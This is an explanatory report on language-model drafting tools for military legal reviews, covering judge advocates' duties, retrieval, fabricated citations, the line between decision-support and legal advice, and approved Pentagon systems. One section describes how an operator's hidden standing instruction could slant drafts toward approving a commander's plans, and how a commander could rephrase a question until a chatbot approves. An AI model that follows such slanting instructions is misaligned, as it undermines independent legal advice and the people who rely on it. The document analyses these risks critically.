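# AI Legal Assistants for Military Lawyers and the Requirement of Attorney Review

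## What military lawyers do and what a language model adds

AI legal assistants for military lawyers are language models, often joined to a search system, that help them sort incoming requests, find the rules that apply and draft written advice. A language model is an AI system that produces text by predicting likely continuations, which it learns to do from very large collections of writing. The advice must still come from a qualified lawyer, who checks the draft and signs it. A commander who sees that signature will assume that a named, licensed lawyer takes responsibility for the text. When a machine wrote most of it, it is hard to decide what the lawyer must do before signing to make that assumption true.

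### Judge advocates and the people they advise

A judge advocate is a licensed lawyer who serves as a military officer and advises commanders or represents clients. The American office dates to 1775, when the Continental Congress appointed William Tudor the first Judge Advocate of the Army, according to *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (West, 2026), a paper for the advocacy group Protect Democracy. Each service now has its own corps of judge advocates, who work alongside civilian lawyers and paralegals.

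Some military lawyers represent individuals. A defense counsel acts for a soldier facing court-martial, and a legal assistance attorney helps a sailor with a will or a lease before a deployment. But most of the writing that a language model might draft comes from lawyers who work for a command. They work under the staff judge advocate, the senior military lawyer on a commander's staff, who is responsible for the legal office's advice. The title is easy to confuse with Judge Advocate General, the top lawyer of a whole service. West explains that the Judge Advocates General counsel their service's leadership on matters such as personnel, legislation and litigation. They do not advise field commanders on combat operations.

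Judge advocates usually advise commanders, who make the final decisions. A judge advocate will give an opinion on whether a proposed strike is lawful, and federal law protects the independence of that opinion, but the commander decides whether to strike and is responsible for the decision. The commander may overrule the lawyer and accept the legal risk. In at least one important situation, however, the commander needs the lawyer's approval. Under Article 34 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, a commander may not send a charge to a general court-martial, the forum for the most serious cases, unless the staff judge advocate has advised in writing that the charge states an offense, that probable cause supports it and that the court would have jurisdiction. Since the end of 2023, independent military prosecutors have decided whether to send charges of murder, sexual assault and some other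 grave offenses to a general court-martial.

### From a request to a signed review

A legal review is a lawyer's written opinion on whether a proposed or completed action complies with the law and regulations that govern it. Practice differs between services and offices, but an ordinary review might begin when night-vision goggles disappear from a battalion's supply room. The commander appoints an officer to investigate, who submits witness statements, findings and a recommendation three weeks later. Before acting on the report, the commander sends the file to the legal office, where a paralegal logs it and checks that it is complete. A supervisor assigns it to a judge advocate, who may well be a captain a year or two out of training. The judge advocate reads the file, looks up the current regulation and checks whether the investigating officer followed the required procedure and whether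 enough evidence supports the findings. If both conditions are met, the investigation is legally sufficient. The judge advocate writes the analysis in a memorandum, a more senior lawyer reads it, and one of them signs. The file then goes back to the commander, who can approve the findings, reject them or have the officer investigate further.

Local legal offices refer questions they cannot settle to higher offices. *Top Air Force JAG Rescinds 55 Years of Legal Opinions* (Savage, 2026) describes how this worked in the Air Force, citing people who knew the system. A judge advocate in the field would write to headquarters about a matter such as an officer's promotion or a request for religious accommodation. The reply opened with a stock phrase ("This responds to your question regarding"), set out the facts and then analyzed the law. Legal reviews generally follow this regular structure, which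 is much of the reason they seem suitable for a language model.

The main kinds differ in the question the lawyer has to answer:

- **Investigations:** did the investigating officer follow the required procedure, and does the evidence support the findings?
- **Separations from service:** may the service discharge this person, on these grounds and after this notice?
- **Ethics:** may an official accept this gift, this trip or this outside job?
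- **Spending:** did Congress provide this money for this purpose, for this period and in this amount?
- **Contracts:** do the competition, the award and the terms follow procurement law?
- **New weapons:** would international law forbid the use of this weapon in some or all circumstances?
- **Targeting:** is this a lawful military objective, and would the expected harm to civilians be excessive against the expected military advantage?

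Not all of these matters fall to judge advocates. *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), a Department of War (formerly Department of Defense) memorandum that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 11 March 2026, recommends dividing the work between judge advocates and the general counsels, who head the civilian lawyers of each military department. Judge advocates would handle military justice, operational law, investigations and military personnel matters. The general counsels would handle contracts and most spending questions, except in operational or deployed settings, where judge advocates would keep them. The two groups may continue to share ethics work. The same spending question could therefore go to a civilian specialist at a home base or to a captain at a deployed headquarters. The captain, who has a much wider portfolio, has more use for a tool that finds the rule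 quickly.

### The duty to have legal advisers at hand

Legal advice on the conduct of war is also a treaty obligation. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 agreement that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states, in peacetime as well as in war, to have legal advisers available, when necessary, to commanders "at the appropriate level". The advisers help commanders decide how to apply the Conventions and the Protocol, and what to teach the troops about them.

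Article 82 binds the more than 170 states that have joined the Protocol, including the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, France and Germany. The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but never ratified it, so Article 82 does not bind the country as treaty law. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the same duty exists in customary law, which would bind every state. In any case, the US has adopted a very similar rule as policy. The Pentagon's directive on its law of war program requires qualified legal advisers at all levels of command.

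Article 82 doesn't specify how many advisers are required, what rank they must hold or what training they need. It would be a stretch to read "legal advisers" as including a computer program, although the drafters had no occasion to rule that out. The word "available" matters more in practice. A lawyer on staff with two hundred files waiting is only barely available, so meeting the treaty duty is partly a staffing problem.

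### Why legal offices want help

In the March memorandum, Hegseth wrote that legal services had in places become duplicative, with unclear lines of responsibility and resources that did not match commanders' priorities. He said judge advocates were doing work that civilian lawyers could do, "resulting in a shortage of critical judge advocate resources". He gave the military departments 45 days to report and six months to carry out any changes. The memorandum's remedy is to move work between lawyers, and it does not mention AI or any other software.

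Hegseth took a different tone in public, demanding a "ruthless, no-excuses review" in the video that accompanied the order, as Olay (2026) reported for the Pentagon's own news service in *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations*. Federal News Network's *DoD launches review of legal offices* quotes the same video as describing the legal shops as "bloated and duplicative". The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, since an organization can have too many lawyers overall and too few where it needs them, but they point to different futures for a legal office. Sean Timmons, a lawyer in private practice, conceded to Federal News Network that clearer roles would be sensible, but expected the review to cut staff and push out experienced people. If Timmons is right, offices will want drafting tools because they have fewer lawyers, but will also have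 fewer people able to spot a bad draft.

The outcome of the review is not public. Just Security's *Armed forces need military justice review panel* noted in May that the 45-day deadline had passed without any published result. By then Hegseth had ordered a larger review and set up a panel for it in a memorandum of 8 May. In a video quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* (2026), he described it as an "ongoing, long-term, department-wide review". The department's general counsel, Earl Matthews, leads it. An earlier body, the Military Justice Review Panel, had 13 independent members and reported to Congress. Hegseth disbanded it in 2025, a few months after it delivered a 238-page study, according to Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026). On 4 November 2026 the Department of War published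 a news story about the new review, listed in Semblen's *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System* (2026), an automated analysis of the story's rhetoric. The word "forthcoming" in the headline suggests that the main work of the review had yet to be done six months after the May memorandum.

West reports that in August 2025 Hegseth authorized up to 600 judge advocates to serve as temporary immigration judges in the Justice Department, for renewable six-month terms. The summary line of Ioanes's *Senate advances effort to investigate use of JAG officers as immigration judges* (2026) describes roughly 600 military lawyers as "used" as immigration judges and prosecutors, but the story itself describes them only as "authorized". Reports of how many actually moved are much lower than that limit. Novelly's *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs* (2026)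 reports "dozens" in temporary posts as immigration judges and special attorneys, and Federal News Network likewise reports dozens going to Minneapolis as federal prosecutors.

Congress has debated the practice but has not stopped it. In *Amendment to H.R. 8800*, Representative Jason Crow, a Democrat and former Army Ranger, proposed limiting judge advocates to cases with a "substantial nexus" to the armed forces' functions. The House Armed Services Committee rejected the amendment 31 to 26 in June 2026, according to Government Executive's *House panel rejects bid to keep military lawyers focused on military work* (2026). Crow had called judge advocates "a limited and specialized resource". The committee's Republican chairman, Mike Rogers, replied that they had assisted federal prosecutors for years and that the work was good training. In the Senate, Elizabeth Warren secured a milder measure,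 a study by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. According to Ioanes, the requirement is in the Senate committee's report rather than the bill, and the results are due by 16 April 2027. The study will examine, among other things, how the loans affect military justice, readiness and the department's remaining legal capacity.

That study is needed, because the evidence on workload is thin. Former uniformed lawyers told Defense One, in a story that Government Executive carried, that Crow's amendment would have relieved overworked military lawyers. They are in a position to know, but the two named in the story also object to the loans for other reasons. In that account, neither side of the House debate gave a figure for how many reviews a judge advocate handles or how long a commander waits for one. The most vivid figure comes from outside military legal offices. West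 reports that a judge advocate on loan as a prosecutor in Minnesota, who had never practiced in federal court before, received nearly 130 cases in a month. A federal judge held the lawyer in civil contempt in February 2026 over the government's failure to obey court orders. This example shows what overload does to a lawyer's attention, but not that the average military legal office is similarly overloaded.

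### How a language model writes

A language model could save the lawyer time in the review of the missing goggles. On a system the service has approved for the material, it could summarize the witness statements, list the exhibits the report cites but does not contain, suggest which regulation applies, and write a first draft of the memorandum in about a minute. Whether the lawyer can rely on any of this depends on how the model generates text.

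The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or piece of a word. It calculates a probability for every token that might come next, given the text so far, then selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. It learned these probabilities in training, when engineers gave it an enormous quantity of writing and adjusted its billions of internal numbers until its predictions matched what people had written. Further training on examples of good answers and on problems with checkable solutions made it better at following instructions and giving correct answers. But it still writes by choosing likely continuations, and it cannot look up a regulation unless someone connects it to a library.

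If a draft reads "the findings are supported by a preponderance of the", the model gives almost all the probability to "evidence", which is correct, because lawyers write that phrase very often. If the sentence continues "in accordance with paragraph", a number should come next, but far fewer documents contain the correct one. The services also revise their regulations and renumber the paragraphs, so the training text may contain three different numbers from three editions. The model may produce the correct number, the number from the 2006 edition, or a correctly formatted number that has never existed. Lawyers use the term "fabricated authority" for a case, rule or quotation in a model's output that does not exist or does not say what is claimed.

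All these versions read equally well, which can mislead a supervising lawyer. When a junior officer writes two assured pages on a regulation, the supervisor can reasonably guess that the officer has read it, because it is hard to write well about a rule one has not looked up. A language model can write fluently about a rule even when it gets the rule wrong. Newer models make fewer errors than older ones and are more likely to indicate uncertainty, which makes them more useful, but their wrong sentences still look just like the correct ones. The supervisor can confirm the rule only by checking the regulation.

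### What retrieval changes

In retrieval, the system fetches documents and then writes its answer from them. Someone first loads a collection, such as the current regulations of one service. Software splits the documents into passages and indexes each by its wording or meaning. When a lawyer asks a question, the system searches the index and gives the model the question along with the few passages that match best. The model still writes one token at a time, but it can now draw on the text of the rule.

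This is a large improvement because the answer can draw on a regulation that came out last week, or on one that was never on the public internet. The lawyer can also check a sentence in the draft against a named passage. Errors are still possible at each step. The search may miss the right passage, or find the rule but not the exception four pages later. The model may misstate what it has been given, and the collection may be out of date.

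A 2026 Air Force decision illustrates that last danger, though it did not involve AI. On 8 October, the service's judge advocates received a message, which Savage published, reminding them that Major General Christopher Eason, the Judge Advocate General, had rescinded all earlier policy memoranda and headquarters opinions, effective 1 September. These were 55 years of the replies to field questions described above. Lawyers "must not cite, rely upon, or apply" them as precedent. A spokesman explained that many of the opinions rested on regulations that the service had since replaced. The Air Force removed them from its active legal database and plans to restore them later in an archive marked for historical research. Local offices may keep their own copies if they flag them as non-authoritative.

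If one of those offices connects a retrieval system to its shared drive, a captain's question about a request for religious accommodation might closely match an opinion from the 1990s. The search would rank that opinion first because no statute or regulation would match the query as closely, and the model would summarize it accurately. Each component would have worked as intended, but the draft would rest on an authority that the lawyer may not use. The flag might not prevent this. If it is on the cover page and the system splits the document into passages, a passage from page four will lack the flag unless the index was built to attach it to every passage.

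The Air Force's two explanations do not fully agree. The October message allows lawyers to consult the old opinions only for "historical context and background research". The spokesman told Savage that they also remain available as "persuasive analytical authority", which permits much more. A system might well point out the conflict if it retrieved both texts, but if it retrieved only one, it would give the captain a clear answer that depended on which document its search ranked higher. A captain who had read both would know to ask the Office of The Judge Advocate General, to which the October message refers all such questions.

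## The difference between decision-support and legal advice

Suppose the main question in the review of the missing night-vision goggles is whether the supply sergeant, Sergeant Ortiz, should pay for them. Four things are then easy to confuse.

Legal information states what the law provides and is the same whoever asks. "A soldier may have to pay for lost equipment if the soldier's negligence caused the loss" is legal information. Decision-support is output, such as sorted files, retrieved rules or a draft, that helps a person decide without making the decision or giving advice. A chart that sets each witness's account of who held the supply-room key beside the regulation's test for negligence is decision-support. Legal advice is a lawyer's application of the law to a client's facts, with a conclusion or recommendation that the client can act on: "The evidence does not show that Sergeant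 Ortiz was negligent, and I recommend that you disapprove the finding." After receiving this advice, the commander decides whether to charge the sergeant for the loss.

Legal information and decision-support overlap, because "information" describes what a text contains and "decision-support" describes how someone uses it. A paragraph of a regulation is information, and it becomes decision-support when it helps a lawyer decide something. Decision-support can also concern particular facts. A draft memorandum about Sergeant Ortiz applies only to him, but it is still only decision-support while it is unread in the lawyer's folder.

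### What turns a text into advice

American courts have long had to distinguish legal information from legal advice because the states forbid people without a law license to practice law. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, summarize the usual rule that anyone may provide general legal information, but only a licensed lawyer may apply legal principles to a person's specific situation. They collected 65 court decisions on unauthorized practice and gave 23 chatbot models the lightly disguised facts of each case. By the courts' standards, 58.4% of the answers were legal advice. This figure is approximate because another language model graded the 26,910 answers, and it agreed with the human graders less than they agreed with each other.

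Under the courts' test, applying the law to someone's facts and telling that person what to do or file is legal advice, whoever or whatever does it. That suits a doctrine meant to catch unlicensed advisers. A commander also needs to know who takes responsibility for the advice, so military legal advice also requires a lawyer who adopts it. A judge advocate who tells a commander over the radio that a strike is lawful has adopted that opinion as fully as one who signs a memorandum.

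A text can do everything that legal advice does even when no lawyer has written or reviewed it. It is decision-support if it goes to a judge advocate who will review it, but it takes the place of advice if it goes straight to the commander.

A commander may overrule the lawyer but may not choose a plainly illegal course, however much legal risk the commander is willing to accept. *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates* (Baker, Altenburg and colleagues, 2025), a primer from an American Bar Association committee, notes that the usual maxim, "JAGs advise; commanders decide", applies to a choice between lawful options. When the options are lawful, the commander is responsible for the choice and the lawyer for the advice.

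The primer also calls for lawyers to separate what the law requires from what is merely prudent. If a machine-written draft says the commander "should" notify Sergeant Ortiz, it may be unclear whether notice is legally required or only prudent, and the lawyer who adopts the draft has to know which.

### Four outputs and who answers for them

| Case | What the output is | Who relies on it | Who answers for it |
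|---|---|---|---|
| A search returns a paragraph of a regulation | Legal information, used as decision-support | The lawyer | The lawyer, for any conclusion drawn from it; the office that maintains the collection, for keeping it current |
| A draft ends "no legal objection" | Decision-support until a lawyer adopts it, then legal advice | The lawyer, then the commander | The lawyer who signs; before that, nobody |
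| A system rates an action red or green | Decision-support on the lawyer's screen; a substitute for advice on the commander's | Whoever sees the rating | The commander, for the action; a lawyer, only if one adopts the rating |
| A commander asks a chatbot and never calls the lawyer | A substitute for advice | The commander | The commander alone |

The search is the clearest case of decision-support if the system returns only the paragraph. But many search tools now put a generated answer above the results. If the captain types "Can the commander charge Sergeant Ortiz?" and the tool writes "Yes, because she signed for the goggles", it has applied the rule to the facts. This seems more likely when the question includes more detail. When Escher and colleagues added the user's location to their prompts, 21 of the 23 models gave legal advice more often, though the median increase was only 4.4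 percentage points.

Lawyers write "no legal objection" to mean that the law does not bar an action, which leaves open whether the action is wise. An AI draft that ends with this phrase reads the same before and after a lawyer adopts it. If the battalion's executive officer opens the draft in a shared folder, the commander may act on advice that no lawyer has given. Marking the file "draft" helps a little, but it would help more if the system left the conclusion blank until the lawyer wrote one, because a stray copy would then contain no conclusion to act on. Under the conduct rules on supervision, a lawyer who signs the draft also takes on duties for work that others prepared.

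The colored rating is a harder case because it reduces the whole analysis to one signal. General Phil Breedlove, a former NATO commander quoted in the primer, describes a commander in combat who will "turn and look at his JAG", whose opinion then "either enables the commander, or suggests caution". The commander can ask the lawyer why, and the lawyer can attach a condition, such as "yes, if the school is empty". A green light might be faster, but it can't express that condition.

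The color also doesn't show what the system measured. It might turn green because the search found no rule against the action, because someone had filled in every box on the form, or because a score passed a threshold that a contractor chose. Red will usually send the matter to a lawyer, while green will usually end the inquiry, so a wrong green is unlikely to be reviewed. A prototype for checking targeting packages already exists, so offices need to decide who will see such a rating before choosing its color.

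### The commander who asks the chatbot

Commanders can now get an answer to a legal question without going to the legal office. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives service members commercial language models on a secure network. National Guard Magazine's *Smarter Tools, Smarter Force* (2026) lists Google's Gemini, ChatGPT and xAI among the platform's tools. *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that on 31 August 2026 the department added ChatGPT Mil for work with controlled unclassified information. This is unclassified government information that people may handle only on approved systems, and it includes much of what a legal office works with. A commander could ask the model about an investigation before the paralegal has logged the file.

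The best-known example, described by Wilkins in *Hegseth’s New Pentagon AI*, is a screenshot that a user posted on Reddit in the platform's first week. The user asked GenAI.mil to pretend that he was a commander who had ordered a missile strike on a suspected drug boat and then a second missile to kill two survivors clinging to the wreckage, and asked whether he had violated department policy. The scenario closely followed a real American strike that was then in dispute. The chatbot answered that several of the actions were clear violations, and called the second order "an unambiguously illegal order that a service member would be required to disobey". Straight Arrow News then found a military source with access to the system who had received a similar answer. The evidence is limited to one screenshot and one anonymous source, but the exchange is plausible.

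The answer was right on the facts in the prompt. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual gives an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. That also made the question easy, because the user had supplied the fact that decides it. A judge advocate would have asked how anyone knew the two people were helpless, whether either was still fighting, and what authority covered the first strike.

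Escher and colleagues, who had four attorneys review ten transcripts each, found the same weakness in civilian matters. When homeowners asked how to stop a sheriff's sale of their house, several models listed options such as filing for bankruptcy. The attorney who reviewed those answers said the critical step was to understand the homeowner's finances and whether a delay would help. Four reviewers are too few to show how often models accept a user's framing, but the example shows how an answer can address the question and still miss the problem.

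The weakness is more serious when the user has a stake in the answer. Cohen (2025), writing about judge advocates' ethics, observes that commanders generally want to take risks and expect their lawyers to show them the legal path, even a gray one. A commander who wants approval can describe the survivors as "crew trying to recover the cargo". If that fails, he can keep rephrasing the question until he gets an answer he likes, which a lawyer in the room would soon notice.

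The chat may not stay private, either. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026) that a defendant's exchanges with a public AI system were not privileged. The defendant, an executive charged with securities fraud, had used Anthropic's Claude on his own initiative to work out his defense. According to Orrick's *Court Rules AI Conversations Are Not Privileged* (2026), one of the court's independent reasons was that an AI is not an attorney. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) argues that the reasoning also reaches some business systems that let non-lawyers ask legal questions, and recommends that lawyers oversee such use. The case does not settle how a court would treat a commander's query on a government network, but a commander would be unwise to assume that it has the same protection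 as a talk with the staff judge advocate.

A pending case, *Nippon Life Insurance Co. v. OpenAI*, bears on whether anyone besides the commander answers for the chatbot's advice. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT practiced law by advising a claimant and drafting dozens of her court filings. According to Escher and colleagues, OpenAI replies that ChatGPT "is not a 'person,' but a tool". The commander therefore had either no adviser, if OpenAI is right, or an unlicensed one, if the insurer is right, and neither would help much at an inquiry. Where the law requires a particular lawyer's opinion, as Article 34 does before a general court-martial, the chatbot's answer cannot meet the requirement.

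There is a serious argument for letting commanders manage without a lawyer when they cannot reach one. In *Empowering Army Leaders*, Smith, an Army judge advocate, expects that units in a large war will often have to limit their radio signals to avoid detection. Brigade lawyers are rarely in the small tactical command posts that control much of the fighting, so Smith wants officers to be able to apply the law of war themselves. Such a commander might well do better with a chatbot than with a half-remembered class. But Smith's remedy is for lawyers to train officers beforehand. Querying a distant server would also require the kind of transmission that Smith wants to eliminate, though a model running on a local computer would avoid that problem. Even with a local model, the commander should log that no lawyer was available and not record the chat as a legal review.

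### The statutes on independent advice

When a judge advocate gives legal advice, federal law protects it from pressure within the Department of Defense. For the Army, the U.S. Code's *Title 10* provides that "no officer or employee of the Department of Defense may interfere with" the Judge Advocate General's ability to give independent legal advice to the service's leaders. The same subsection, which Congress added in 2004, protects the ability of judge advocates serving with military units, such as the captain reviewing the goggles file, "to give independent legal advice to commanders".

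The other services have parallel provisions. One section of the U.S. Code covers lawyers who advise the Air Force and Space Force, and section 8088, which West quotes, covers the Navy. The Marine Corps rule, formerly 10 U.S.C. 5046, is now section 8046. Baker and colleagues point out that the Legal Counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff has similar protection.

The Army provision doesn't define "interfere" or "independent", and it attaches no penalty. It protects the giving of advice, so a commander who listens to the lawyer and then disagrees has not violated it. It also didn't stop Hegseth from firing the Judge Advocates General of the Army and the Air Force in early 2025. When asked about the firings, he called the lawyers "roadblocks" to the president's orders. West argues that the firings warned every junior lawyer that they could suffer for giving unwelcome advice. Congress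 has since required the Secretary to give it notice and a reason within five days after removing a Judge Advocate General, and the Army section of the U.S. Code now has a subsection on early removal. The new rule doesn't cover lower-ranking lawyers, such as a captain who loses a good assignment.

### When someone else configures the tool

Whoever sets up a drafting tool chooses the model, the documents it searches and its standing instructions. Standing instructions are text that the operator places before every question, usually where the user can't see it. Each of these choices can change what the lawyer reads.

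A comparison by Escher and colleagues suggests how much a vendor's choices affect whether a model gives legal advice. Between releasing Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic removed a passage that treated legal advice as a hazard from the principles it publishes for its models. Fable 5 gave legal advice 35.6 percentage points more often than Haiku 4.5. The two models differ in other ways, so the policy change may not account for the whole gap. Other developers can still restrict legal advice by filtering a model's output. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training such filters, permits general information about the law but bars advice specific to an individual's circumstances. A filter that applied this rule would let the captain receive the regulation but not a draft.

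Both examples concern whether a system will advise at all, not whether its advice is biased toward approving what a commander proposes, which matters more for independence. An operations officer tired of timid drafts might introduce that bias with a standing instruction: "Support the commander's intent. Raise an objection only where a regulation expressly prohibits the action." The draft on Sergeant Ortiz would then omit the weakness of the evidence of negligence, since no regulation expressly prohibits a commander from believing a weak witness. The captain could find every citation correct and sign the draft, because checking citations would not reveal the omission.

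This is arguably no different from buying a legal database. The services have always chosen their lawyers' research tools, and nobody thinks a contracting officer interferes with legal advice by picking the cheaper subscription. Database editors decide what to include, write the summaries and rank the results. Judge advocates also work from files that the commander's own investigating officer put together. The lawyer remains free to look elsewhere, disagree with the tool and write "legally objectionable", and the statute protects that freedom. If it also covered every choice that affects what a lawyer reads, no one in the department could safely buy software. A shared tool might even strengthen independence, since a captain under pressure could show that the service's own system had raised the same objection.

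The comparison fails, however, when the tool applies the law. A database returns published text with a source and a date, which defense counsel and the judge can also look up. If the text were slanted, someone with opposing interests would probably notice. A drafting tool writes new text about this client's facts and proposes the conclusion, which is the work the statute protects. If the command writes the tool's standing instructions, the client has shaped its lawyer's first draft. A lawyer who hears a commander's demand knows about the pressure and can resist it, but an instruction the lawyer never sees can affect the draft without anyone pressuring the lawyer. The lawyer may not be able to switch tools, because military lawyers may enter controlled unclassified information only into approved systems, as DeLaCerda explains in *Large Language Models*.

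The second argument is better for standing instructions, and the first is better for the choice of model. One test is to imagine an officer giving the same instruction to the judge advocate in person. "Cite the paragraph number" would be acceptable. "Find no objection unless a regulation expressly prohibits it" would be interference, and typing it into a settings page should not change that. The choice of documents can be either acceptable or interference. Leaving out an obsolete manual is routine maintenance, but leaving out the Judge Advocate General's current guidance because it is inconvenient would be hard to defend.

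The test does not reach vendors, because the statutes bind officers and employees of the Department of Defense. A company that changes its model's defaults does not violate them, even if the change makes every draft in the Army more permissive. Protection against that has to come from the contract and from whoever controls the settings. The Department of War's March 2026 memorandum required any reorganization to preserve the Judge Advocates General's statutory independence. It also gave them, or the general counsels for their own lawyers, "management, oversight, direction, and control" of how those lawyers carry out their legal functions. The memorandum does not mention software, but configuring a tool that drafts legal conclusions is fairly plainly a legal function. On that reading, the legal chain has authority over the settings, and the captain who signs a draft should at least be able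 to see what they are.

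## Which systems may be used and what may be entered

Before a captain types anything about Sergeant Ortiz into a language model, two questions need answers: whether the Department of Defense has approved the system for controlled unclassified information (CUI), and whether the system will keep the client's confidences. DeLaCerda, a lieutenant colonel who advises Air Force Global Strike Command, set out both questions in the Air Force's *JAG Reporter*. They are separate because some clients need protection from people inside the government, and the CUI rule mainly keeps information away from people outside it.

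### Why approval for CUI is not enough

The Pentagon's CUI instruction, DoDI 5200.48, allows official work with CUI only on the department's own systems or those of approved contractors. In a legal office, CUI includes law enforcement reports and personnel, financial and health records, so lawyers cannot use a public chatbot for most real files, however strict its privacy terms. A service may also add its own limits. Navy guidance from 2023, for example, recommended against any operational use of commercial models, even without CUI.

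The duty of confidentiality comes from the professional conduct rules, the binding ethical rules that each licensing state issues and each service adapts. It covers all "information relating to the representation of a client", and lawyers must make reasonable efforts to keep others from accessing it. Lawyers who use a language model therefore need to know where the system stores prompts, who can read them and whether anyone trains a model on them. Under the bar guidance that DeLaCerda surveyed, lawyers who are not confident about these points should not use the system. Some of that guidance, including the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, also calls for the client's informed consent.

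DeLaCerda illustrates the gap between the two rules with a court-martial. Prosecutors and defense counsel belong to the same corps, and both may have accounts on the same approved system. If the defense counsel's prompts reach the prosecutor, the CUI has stayed on an approved system, but the client's secret has reached the person who can do the most damage with it. DeLaCerda adds that exposure inside the military can be worse than exposure to the public because the community is so close-knit. Conversely, a commercial service might meet a state bar's confidentiality requirements and still be prohibited for anything that contains CUI.

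One lawyer's prompt could reach the other in several ways. DeLaCerda mentions that if the operator trains the model on old prompts, fragments could appear in later answers. A model does not learn from a prompt while answering it, so this leak is possible only if the operator later trains on the prompts. Ordinary sharing seems more likely. A paralegal might put the defense file in a folder that the whole legal office searches, or an administrator might open a stored chat.

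Removing the sensitive facts first is an unsatisfactory workaround, for two reasons DeLaCerda gives. The line between protected and unprotected information is often unclear, so the lawyer may enter something protected by mistake. And without the facts of the case, a model can't write much of use about it. If a lawyer asks how to question "a witness who changed his account", the answer will be a page of textbook advice about short leading questions. Each added detail improves the answer, so the lawyer is always tempted to add another. But once the prompt says that the witness is a supply clerk, that the dispute is over a key and that the two statements are nine days apart, anyone in the battalion could identify the case.

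### The systems now available

The Pentagon sorts cloud services into "impact levels" by the sensitivity of the information they may hold. The definitions below follow the *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which authorizes the services.

| Impact level | Information it covers | AI systems at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Information cleared for public release | Not suitable for client files |
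| 4 | CUI | A service at this level may hold CUI, but the main chatbots have the higher authorization |
| 5 | CUI and national security systems | Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT Mil on GenAI.mil; CamoGPT; Ask Sage |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Ask Sage |

DeLaCerda's list of tools, based on sources up to July 2025, is now out of date. He named two military chatbots, the Air Force's NIPRGPT and the Army's CamoGPT, and judged such tools too experimental to offer much help yet. The main system today is GenAI.mil, where ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government joined Google's Gemini on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that all three models have cleared Impact Level 5, the highest authorization for sensitive unclassified data. The Pentagon had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but dropped it in a dispute over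 contract terms on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

Commercial models now run inside an approved government environment, so a lawyer can no longer tell from the brand name whether a tool is allowed. A captain may enter CUI into ChatGPT Mil on a government laptop but not into ordinary ChatGPT, which looks much the same.

NIPRGPT had 700,000 users before the Air Force shut it down in December 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. The U.S. Marine Corps' January 2026 message, *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance*, announces that NIPRGPT is "in the process of sunsetting" and will no longer be available. The message is sometimes described more strongly, as an order to stop using the tool, and Semper Admin Portal's summary for Marines, *MARADMIN 018/26* (2026), lists "Halt use of NIPRGPT"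 as an action item. Either way, the tool is unavailable, but an office that used it may still need to account for its old chats, which can be official records.

The Army has kept CamoGPT, but in a smaller role. An Army spokesperson told DefenseScoop in January 2026 that it had gone back to being a research and development platform (*Army's CamoGPT won't be phased out*). For everyday work, the Army has a separate Enterprise LLM Workspace, which offers more than 23 commercial models. The workspace runs on Ask Sage, a commercial platform, and is accredited for CUI, according to the U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025), an article that the workspace drafted.

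The sources disagree on how sensitive the material entered into CamoGPT may be. DefenseScoop reports that it protects CUI and "certain classified information", but the listing on Tradewind AI, a Pentagon marketplace for AI products, describes a prototype at Impact Level 5, which does not cover Secret material. They may be describing separate installations, so a lawyer should follow the authorization for the installation in use.

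The Marine Corps' January message expressly lets Marines keep using CamoGPT and other qualifying systems for their approved purposes. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls GenAI.mil the only approved AI platform, which is too strong, at least for the Marines.

### Names, records and medical notes

Approval for CUI did not at first cover everything in a legal file. The Marine Corps message allowed CUI on GenAI.mil but barred personally identifiable information, such as names and Social Security numbers, along with protected health information and classified information. CDO Magazine reported the same limits on personal and health data and a 30 April deadline for moving to the platform. Read literally, the rule barred the whole investigation into the missing goggles, since every witness statement has a name on it.

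The rule has since loosened. Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform* describes a newer authorization, which the portal received on 29 November 2026. It permits 36 categories of personal information, including names, military records, legal status and law enforcement information. Protected health information is still banned, but "medical information" is one of the 36 categories, so the portal tells Marines to keep medical records and healthcare data out. A witness's remark that the clerk was on crutches is probably acceptable, but a clinic's treatment note is not.

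A second U.S. Marine Corps message, *Announcement of Enterprise Artificial Intelligence, Data, and Software Information Resource Manual* (2026), issued in July, also requires a privacy impact assessment and approval for each specific use of personal or health information, "regardless of platform accreditation". The portal presents the November authorization as replacing the January message on data types, but does not mention the July requirement. A Marine legal office could reasonably argue that the new authorization already includes the necessary assessment. It would be safer to get that confirmed in writing before uploading a large number of investigations. Lawyers in the other services need to confirm that the list applies to them, because the account of it comes from a Marine site.

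### Legal research tools and classified networks

A general chatbot, even an approved one, does not come with a database of legal sources. GenAI.mil can search the web and answer from files that the user uploads. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that the platform had no API access, so other software could not connect to it. If that is still true, a legal office cannot link its case files or a subscription database to GenAI.mil. Someone has to choose and upload each document by hand, which is slow but makes a person look at what is entered.

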